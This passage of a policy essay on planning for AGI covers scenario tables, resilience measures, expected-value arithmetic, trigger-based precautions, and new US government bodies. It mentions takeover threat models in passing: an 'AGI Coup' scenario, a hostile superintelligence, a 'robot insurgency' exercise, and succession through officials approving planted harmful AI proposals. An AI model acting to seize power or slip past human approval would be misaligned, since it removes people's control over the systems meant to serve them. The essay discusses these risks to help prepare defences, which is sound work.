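| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing (a war) |

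The number of actors depends largely on how much computing power AGI needs. Export controls on chips could keep the number small. It could grow quickly if a breakthrough made training cheap or if developers shared their research or model weights. The two variables also affect each other, because cheap training would make it harder for the United States or anyone else to dominate.

Pavel and colleagues chose these scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so the number of bad outcomes in the table is not evidence of how likely a bad outcome is. The scenarios are more useful for exposing assumptions. The coalition scenario, for instance, assumes that military defences that use AI keep pace with attacks that use it. If attackers began to win consistently, planners would have reason to expect one of the other outcomes.

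The scheme has no variable for how fast AI improves itself, and it leaves out merger. It also measures success by the power of states, which can hide succession. The United States could gain power over China while Americans lost their influence over the United States, and the outcome would still count as an American gain. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, including a plateau in AI's abilities, which the RAND scenarios largely assume will not happen.

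RAND has also run exercises on how the American government might respond to AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. If a government waits until a crisis to define AGI, the definition it chooses may therefore determine its policy.

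### Resilience for people who doubt all four accounts

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a normal technology and recommend resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They prefer this to non-proliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They argue that non-proliferation gets harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and that it leaves society dependent on those few organisations, any of which might fail.

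Fraudulent email illustrates their case. A request for a persuasive message looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so restricting the AI model blocks honest users or lets fraud through. An email filter can catch the fraudulent message whoever sent it and whichever model they used.

Many such defences are useful even if AI hardly improves, which lowers the break-even probability. If stronger hospital computer systems cost 1 and save 0.8 by stopping ordinary hackers, the expected AI-related benefit only has to cover the remaining 0.2. With L = 100 and e = 0.2 as before, the break-even probability falls from 5% to 1%.

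People who take AGI seriously have reached similar conclusions. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win a race or slow AI down. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe another RAND exercise, in which participants facing a "robot insurgency" prioritized fast technical analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

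Luuk suggests that such work might start with a "disaster waiting to happen", in which equipment that could cause a catastrophe already exists and only a narrow authorisation step prevents its misuse. Requiring a second, independent approval could help against a superintelligence, a human hacker or an angry employee.

The main weakness of resilience is that e may be very small when the attacker is far more capable than the defenders. A measure that costs 1 and averts 1% of a loss of 100 from a hostile superintelligence would break even on that ground alone only if the attack were certain. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour releasing models openly to encourage competition, which conflicts with protecting model weights. Resilience is therefore a good plan for people who doubt all four accounts and a useful supplement for everyone else, but it can't replace alignment for people who expect superintelligence.

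### Plans with triggers

Planners can decide now when they would take an expensive precaution. They choose something to observe, set a threshold, and agree on what they will do if the observation crosses it. MacAskill and Moorhouse would mark the start of an intelligence explosion at the point where AI had automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They fear that people would otherwise see a series of modest advances and never agree that something serious was happening. Until the threshold is crossed, the plan requires little beyond designing and running the tests.

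A good trigger changes the probability that planners should use. Suppose a harm has a 5% chance of occurring, and a warning sign appears in 90% of cases where the harm is on its way and in 10% of cases where it isn't. If the sign appears, the probability rises to about 32%. With the same L and e as before, precautions costing up to 6.4 are worth taking. If no sign appears, the probability falls to about 0.6%, and only precautions costing less than about 0.12 are worthwhile. Most alarms would still be false, so governments should be able to reverse the action they take in response.

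The threshold also has to leave time to act. If AI ability doubles every four months and the response takes a year, the trigger should be an eighth of the dangerous level. By this reasoning, waiting until AI does half of research labour may be too late for some actions. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that machine-learning researchers can now influence companies by refusing to work for them, but will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

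Each account needs its own trigger. The thresholds in these examples are invented:

| Account | Observation | Threshold | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Share of AI research labour that AI has automated | 25% | Companies wait 90 days before using new models for AI research |
| Singularity (merger) | Information that healthy people can send through an implant in ordinary work | 20 bits a second | Protections for people who refuse implants take effect |
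| Superintelligence | Results on tasks chosen by outsiders | AI beats leading experts in nine fields out of ten | Governments cut AI's access to critical systems |
| Succession | Share of planted harmful proposals that officials approve | 20% | Officials may approve only a limited number of AI drafts a day |

A trigger is of little use if the organisation that is meant to act on it can also decide whether the threshold has been crossed, or is free to do nothing. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has both weaknesses. An outside body should measure whether the threshold has been crossed, and someone else should be legally required to act on the result.

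### What the American government has set up

A Pentagon committee has the clearest mandate of any American body to plan for AGI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the law behind it, which is part of the defence authorisation act for 2026. The act required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members must study which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and write a strategy covering how people can override AI. They must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

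It is unclear how much work the committee has done. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that it existed, although the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. The act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans, which may help keep officials' attention on the committee. The act doesn't define AGI or specify any observation that would require the Pentagon to act.

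Another part of the act requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this is not due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used solely for research or testing, so a powerful model that a small team used for planning could escape assessment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also favours speed, stating that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This judgement about probabilities and losses would be easier to test if the Pentagon published its estimates.

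The White House has its own Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. This would fit the administration's approach, since the vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). An industry body might have plenty of expertise, but it would not be independent.

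The whole federal government has now officially adopted Trump's loose use of "super intelligence" to mean AI, although some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The Pentagon's chief AI office is now the Super Intelligence Office, but its mission and programmes haven't changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

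Congress may create its own body. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a select panel on AI. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their powers. The steering committee's report is due in the new Congress's first month, when members could use it to press for a definition of AGI and for triggers that would require officials to act.
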